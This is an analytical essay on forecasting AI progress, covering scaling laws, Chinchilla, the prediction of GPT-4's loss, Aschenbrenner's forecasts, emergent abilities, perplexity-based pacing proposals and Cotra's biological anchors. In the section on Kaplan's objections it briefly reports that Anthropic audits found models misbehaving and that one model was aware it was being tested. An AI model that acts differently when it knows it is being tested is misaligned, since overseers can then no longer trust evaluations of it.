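Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as the small example and ten times as much training data. The avoidable loss halves, from 0.49 to 0.25, but the total loss falls by only 11% because E stays the same. Perplexity falls from 8.9 to 6.9. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so this improvement takes 100 times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only 0.12. The law therefore predicts diminishing returns from the start, at least in loss.

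Kaplan's team had advised anyone with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team corrected this, finding that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, Kaplan's advice leads to a model 166 times larger, compared with 32 times under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's team tested the correction by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, which used about the same computation. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on a wide range of tests.

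Part of the mistake came from how Kaplan's team measured short training runs. A training program changes the parameters in large steps at first and smaller steps towards the end, and the smaller steps help lower the loss. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same number of tokens and used the loss partway through to estimate what less data would achieve. A run planned to be short would have reached the smaller steps sooner and had a lower loss at that point. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

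Hoffmann's result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio barely changes with scale because the two exponents are nearly equal. The rule accounts only for training compute. A company with many users may train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as Meta did with Llama.

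### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began. They fitted a curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and predicted the loss on OpenAI code that they had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI published it together with the result, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account that the prediction came first.

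Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so the team also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

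OpenAI also gave an example of a skill that would have been hard to predict. Models were given a description of a bet and how it turned out, then asked whether taking it was wise. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its result, but GPT-4 reversed this trend.

### The scaling hypothesis

A scaling law predicts a model's error, and the scaling hypothesis adds that useful general ability will follow as the error falls. The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument for the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A model learning to predict text first picks up which letters and words are common, then grammar, which removes most of the error. The remaining error is small but hard to remove. To predict the next line of an argument or a story, a model has to keep track of who knows what and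 what follows from what. If training keeps pushing the error down, at some point the easiest way to improve is to learn to reason, so a small fall in error could bring a large gain in ability.

Branwen also cited evidence that the human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain. From this he predicted that models much larger than GPT-3 would keep gaining new abilities without a fundamentally new design. GPT-3 was already out, so only later results can test his prediction.

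Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a bolder claim in a 2014 conference talk. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in a tenth of a second can involve only about ten steps in sequence. Sutskever concluded that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in that time, and that with enough data and a big enough network "success is guaranteed". He was broadly right about perception, although the best image networks soon had over a hundred layers. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that people need time to think about.

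Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has described an internal document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter less than a few inputs, mainly computation, plenty of good and varied data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling. By his later account, he counted both text prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives. That would be an impressive forecast of what happened after 2024, but what he published at the time should count for more. In *AI and Compute* (2018), he and Danny Hernandez reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, and advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day.

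These forecasts did well between 2020 and 2023. One common measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Someone who agreed with Branwen would have found these gains much less surprising than someone who agreed with Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. But the forecasts mostly predicted the direction of progress, and none of the three had a way to predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

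### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this view to make dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computation in the largest training runs was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic progress was adding about another half. He projected that together these would raise effective compute roughly 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think.

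He took his threshold from an analogy with schooling. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student, and the increase in effective compute between them was about as large as the one he expected by 2027. He argued that another jump of that size could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he describes a single past jump by comparison with children's ages and assumes that the next will bring an equal gain in ability.

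| Forecast of June 2024 | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will learn to reason at length before they answer | Right; OpenAI's o1 did so three months later |
| Models will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Right for exams and mathematics, but not for whole jobs |
| AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence by the end of the decade | Not yet due |

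His best prediction was about reasoning at length. In mid-2024, models mostly answered after what he compared to a few minutes of thought. He wrote that letting them use millions of tokens, the equivalent of months of thought, might help as much as several orders of magnitude of extra training. The forecast for 2027 looks much more plausible than it did in 2024, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) treats a superhuman AI researcher as something companies have yet to build.

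His prediction of where the gains would come from has been less accurate. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year from there, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models may be exceptions. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic said "most", so its Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

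Aschenbrenner forecast the growth of computation multiplied by efficiency, so faster growth in one can make up for slower growth in the other. This makes the forecast robust, but it also means he could be right about 2027 even if he was wrong about computation.

### Smooth error, sudden abilities

Scaling laws are smooth, but abilities often seem to appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On several arithmetic tasks, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If abilities do appear without warning, extrapolating from small models will miss them.

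Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. If researchers give credit for each correct digit instead, the jump disappears.

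This explains many of the jumps and removes the suspicion that something mysterious happens inside the model at a certain size, but it is less useful for forecasting. People who need a sum or a program usually need all of it to be right, so for them the jump is real. To predict the jump, a forecaster has to measure q in smaller models and know how many steps must go right, as OpenAI did for short programs. For a new kind of task there may be no useful measurement. When OpenAI released a graph of its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on it (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

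### The 2024 dispute over pretraining

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at other companies. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off, and called the 2010s "the age of scaling". In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to learn from. Marcus said he had been right all along. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "there is no wall", and Amodei also expected scaling to continue.

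Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

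So the reports of a slowdown at OpenAI were right, but some people mistook it for a lasting limit. Anthropic's models had a shorter pause in improvement. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. It lists 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December 2026. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

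OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and its graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it had little test data, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the bend.

The slow period also doesn't show that the scaling law had failed. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was much larger than GPT-4o and had a lower loss, 0.876 against 0.904. At OpenAI's average pace in those years, that was more than a year's worth of improvement. But this improvement took a lot of computation, as the law implies, and another way of using computation was about to produce more ability.

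### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts showed its score on a mathematics contest rising roughly with the logarithm of computation, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning before an answer. In one sense this was still scaling, applied to these two stages instead of pretraining. But figures from Jiqizhixin (机器之心) show that the new gains barely appeared in pretraining loss.

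| Model | Pretraining loss, on its own company's data | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss still matters over longer periods, since the latest models have both the lowest losses and the highest scores. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tries to separate the effect of lower loss from that of other improvements in 19 open-weight reasoning models. At equal perplexity, scores rise by about 6.9 index points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. By that estimate, about half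 of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. The sample covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning produced a lasting speed-up. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds that three of its four measures of ability began to rise faster around when reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index of coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike most of what companies train for. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice, so both may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*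 suggests that the boost could end once companies use as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

It would be an oversimplification to credit reinforcement learning with everything since, because pretraining loss at both companies also fell quickly in 2026.

### Kaplan's account and the perplexity proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a safety proposal. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His reason for using perplexity comes close to the scaling hypothesis. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Perplexity also sums up many abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

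Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasting is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. A limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

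Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could make a model's loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Companies might also put more reinforcement learning into smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, but this is weak evidence because the model with the strongest pretraining was also the most aware that it was being tested.

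Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's limit as one measure among several, although they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, reaching that milestone no longer requires lower loss, and a forecaster who tracks only loss could miss it.

Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. This is a change of emphasis for the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws. Notes on an earlier talk of his, *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, describe scaling as the key driver of progress, in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies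 need it for experiments, making training data and reinforcement learning, so the size of a single run is no longer the main measure of how much they use.

### A theory or a trend?

The scaling-centric view is best described as a theory of why a trend should continue. The scaling law is a trend that researchers found by measurement, and they can extend it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, without knowing why the exponents are what they are. The scaling hypothesis adds a theory of why a better predictor should become more generally able. Aschenbrenner extended trends in computation and efficiency, and relied on this theory for his confidence that ability would keep pace.

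That kind of theory is useful when it predicts something the trend alone would not, as it did in 2020. There was no long record of language models becoming generally useful, and the theory gave a few people a reason to spend a hundred times more on the next one. It should also predict when progress will stall, but it has done this less well. If pretraining had been the main source of ability, OpenAI's progress should have slowed between 2023 and 2025, when its models' pretraining loss was almost flat, but progress sped up.

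Supporters can answer that reinforcement learning is also scaling. That answer is fair for Amodei if his 2017 document contained what he now recalls, and for Aschenbrenner, who wrote about longer reasoning before o1. Algorithmic progress is harder to reconcile with the claim that *known* methods would be enough. If new methods account for most of the recent gains, that claim was at least incomplete. Such gains would fit better with Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson", which leaves room for new general methods as long as they make good use of computation.

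Gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more computation, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster could credit the extra gain to the algorithm or to the computation that made it worth using. Effective compute multiplies algorithmic efficiency by the amount of computation, so forecasters who use it don't have to choose. But if they infer the efficiency gain from models' performance, they can't then cite effective compute as independent evidence of what caused that performance.

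Forecasting a date for human-level AI also requires a threshold for what counts as human-level, which scaling laws don't provide. Aschenbrenner based his on a comparison of models to students of different ages. Four years earlier, the Biological Anchors report had tried to derive one from the human brain.

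## Forecasts from the amount of computation in a brain

The human brain is the one system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so it is the obvious place to look for a threshold. A forecaster can estimate how much computation a brain does, then use the growth in computing power to work out when computers will match it. But nobody knows whether a machine needs as much computation as a brain, much more, or much less.

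### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent years writing programs that let robots see, and noticed that their abilities grew with the speed of the computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he gives speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, and at 100 it could follow a road. He used the eye to estimate the speed that a whole mind would need:

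1. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

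Moravec's estimate for the brain assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because he had no separate evidence for that fraction and could have chosen a different one to fit a different machine.

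A machine with human abilities would make economic sense only if it cost less than a person, so he estimated when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he predicted that they would reach this point in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he had estimated the brain at only 10¹³ operations a second and expected a $1,000 machine to match it by 2030. Ten years later he had raised his estimate of the brain tenfold but expected the machine sooner, because computers were improving faster.

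In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988, $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ | 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
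| Moravec 1988, $1,000 computer | 10¹³ | 2030 | A $699 graphics card passed this in 2017 |
| Moravec 1998, $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | $999 graphics cards passed this by 2025, at the low precision neural networks use |
| Kurzweil 1999, $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | Graphics cards of 2020 were more than 100 times too slow |

Graphics cards need the rest of a computer and do only some kinds of arithmetic this quickly, but those are the kinds that neural networks use. Moravec's hardware forecasts were therefore very good. In a later text, quoted by the Foresight Institute, he judged that personal computers of 2008 about matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. A human brain weighs 15,000 times as much, which is 14 doublings, so his forecast of the 2020s was still on course.

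### Why ability did not arrive with the hardware

The fastest supercomputer of late 2010 did about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 26 times Moravec's higher estimate for the brain, but nobody could have programmed it to think like a person. Moravec had already argued that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap computers. In his view, owners of supercomputers used them for physics because there was no point in spending $20 million to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

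The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 whether this meant that a few researchers with supercomputers could get far ahead of everyone else. Companies eventually concentrated enormous amounts of computation on a few projects, and AI improved quickly once they did, but by then they also had deep learning and the text of the internet.

A more basic problem is that Moravec's threshold was the speed needed to run a mind, and didn't account for training one. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that did well at Turing's game, needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a machine with 10¹⁴ operations a second could in principle produce more than 100 tokens a second, which is plenty for conversation. Training takes far more computation. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take the same machine almost a century.

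Moravec distinguished the computing power needed to train a program from the power needed to run it. He expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots, then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now do much the same. But a computer that powerful would need about a month to train GPT-3 and about six years to train GPT-4.

Moravec also never claimed that machines would match people as soon as the hardware was cheap enough. His *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, predicts that robots with 100 trillion instructions a second will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He thought most human skill was unconscious, and he expected robots to acquire it in stages, much as animals had. 2050 is still more than twenty years away, and at present his forecast looks too late.

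Kurzweil, by contrast, missed the hardware date badly, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute version by 2025. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which has much stricter rules, is still open. He expected the software to come from studying how the brain works in detail, but it came from training on text. If he wins, his arithmetic will deserve little of the credit, because he was wrong about both the amount of hardware and the source of the software.

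### Six guesses at the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training directly. The foundation wanted to know how urgent work on AI risk was. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when somebody will be able to afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies, working together, would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

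She started with a figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain, ten times Moravec's. She added another factor of ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. The cost of training then depends on three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × D

- F is the computation the model does in a subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Her central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP.
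- D is the number of training examples. A network that did 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Scaling laws suggested that it would need about 10¹³ examples.
- H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse.

H is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for one that learns to run a company, because the results of a decision take that long to appear. H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges, each a thousand times longer than the one before. She added three estimates that use other facts about biology. The table gives her median for each of these "anchors", and her probability that it needs the least computation of the routes that work with 2020 methods.

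| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network; examples last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; examples last years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network; examples last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
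| Long horizon | A brain-sized network; examples last about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

Later accounts sometimes give different numbers. For example, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

The lifetime anchor begins with 32 years of thinking at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because human-designed machines are usually much less efficient than natural ones. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm. Together they did about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second.

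She also tested her anchors against what AI could already do. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with about 10²³ FLOP. That is less computation than evolution used in one second, yet AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the first animals with neurons, so she doubted that training would need more computation than evolution had used in total. The genome anchor did poorly on another test. If it were right, training a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person would have cost about $2 million, and nobody had built one.

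Cotra based one adjustment on the absence of a transformative model rather than on biology. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough to train one, some company would already have done so. She therefore ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's original range and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

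The report also contains a good forecast about how models would be trained. To automate customer service, Cotra suggested training a language model on text from the internet, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT two years later. She also expected models trained on short horizons to help with programming and research, and they do. Her forecast that they would do dexterous factory work, such as tying knots, has been less successful.

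### From the threshold to 2052

To get a date, Cotra had to estimate how fast the world would approach these thresholds. She used three growth terms, starting in 2025:

- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. That would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
- **Price.** The cost of a given amount of computation would halve every two and a half years.
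- **Algorithms.** The computation needed for a transformative model would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The total improvement by 2100 would be between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and thought a reasonable person could defend anything from 2040 to 2080. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

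In August 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and partly because she was now using a somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative.

Tom Davidson extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra had treated transformative AI as arriving all at once, but Davidson pointed out that weaker systems would come first, attract investment and do some of the research on chips and algorithms. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, measured by economic value. His thresholds still came mostly from Cotra, but the added investment and automated research brought the median forecast forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s.

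### The growth rate that was wrong

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with these assumptions. John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies the result to Cotra's. According to the post, both models assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, because computation grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

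An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year. A point just above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so the corrected rate moves the date of reaching it from 2042 to 2032.

But 2042 is ten years earlier than Cotra's published median. Her three growth terms multiply to about 2.5 times a year, and Crox compared that rate with about 12 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the same increase takes 30 years and ends in 2050, which is much closer to her result. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor if it had started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

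| Anchor | At 2.5 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2039 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

The table leaves out the limits on spending and on algorithmic progress, so the last few dates are not realistic. It still shows how much the growth rate matters, since the anchors are spread over 33 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. It also suggests that the world has already passed the lifetime anchor without getting transformative AI. This slightly supports Cotra's forecast, because she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

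Most of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimates of spending and price implied a largest training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is within the range of outside estimates for that year's biggest models, about 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶. But her assumptions implied that algorithms would become three to six times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, while Epoch's rate implies about 240 times.

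Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image recognition but could not yet work directly on a transformative task. Her argument was sensible, but it made her estimate less accurate, because even the unadjusted rate of improvement, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. Alexander thinks this is because AlexNet was by then an old and fairly easy target, with less room for improvement than the hardest tasks of the day.

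The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. Epoch's threefold figure goes back to a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to improvements of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. If computation also grows 3.6 times a year, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take 15 years at the lowest rate and 9 at the highest. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains is consistent with a high rate, but he didn't give a figure.

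### Objections to the method

Several critics had noticed the weak point before the data were available. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was essentially an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also said that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on a single paper about image recognition and, by her own account, had spent less time on it than on any other part. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) also points out that she had put most of her effort into the 2020 thresholds and relatively little into the growth terms.

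Nostalgebraist was wrong to focus on Moore's law, since falling prices were one of the things Cotra got about right. His broader complaint was correct, because she had put her effort into the part of the model where errors change the date less. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by two and a half years at her growth rate, while her error in the growth rate moved it by almost twenty.

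Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, made a related criticism in 2022. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for price and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. This explains why the model gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, even though Cotra considered thresholds that differ by a factor of 10¹³. If it arrives by then, her surprise will be about 3.6 bits.

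Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and machines use computation differently, just as they use power differently, so we can't infer how much computation a machine needs from how much a brain uses.

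He also doubted that anyone can substitute computation for better algorithms at a steady rate. Alexander's review of *Bio Anchors* quotes his example. On Cotra's assumptions, ten years of better algorithms cut the computation needed by roughly a factor of 10, so someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers, and they wouldn't have known how to use the extra computation.

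The example is convincing for the years before deep learning, but less so for the period Cotra was forecasting. She assumed the methods of 2020, and most progress since then has come from larger and better versions of them. Alexander counts this as a success for her, because Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 changed the trend but was too small a change to count as a new approach.

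A critic of this defence replied the same month that reasoning models were exactly what Yudkowsky had been talking about. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the improvement came from a new way of using computation. The dispute is hard to settle because Cotra's framework can accommodate almost any discovery. Once a new method works, someone can calculate how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement and call that algorithmic progress. Progress still fits the framework, but this is only weak evidence for it.

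The critic also attacked how Cotra combined her anchors. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If five independent estimates are each wrong by about a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. A weighted average of six incompatible theories, by contrast, helps only if at least one of them is close to the truth. The critic's favourite example was the evolution anchor, in which worms do nearly all the computation, although they contributed almost nothing to the design of the human brain.

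Alexander answers this kind of complaint by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that a model with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same median date. He is right about the median, but this means that most of the biology made little difference to that date, which depends on whether the medium-horizon anchor is sound.

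The evidence so far about that anchor is mixed. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Llama 3.1 405B needs two or three trillion FLOP per second to talk at human speed, which makes it about the size of two or three mouse brains on her scale, yet it can hold a conversation that people mistake for a human one. Language seems to take far less computation than she assumed a transformative model would need. Models have also learned to do software tasks that take people hours, although most of their training consisted of predicting the next token. That fits the short-horizon anchor better than the medium one. But none of these models is transformative yet, and one that is might turn out to be much larger or need much longer practice.

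Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, in the sense that few people who follow AI closely would now defend the 2050s. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed before then or people would invent something better. The argument was reasonable, but it gives no date, and someone could have made a similar one in 1970. He offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

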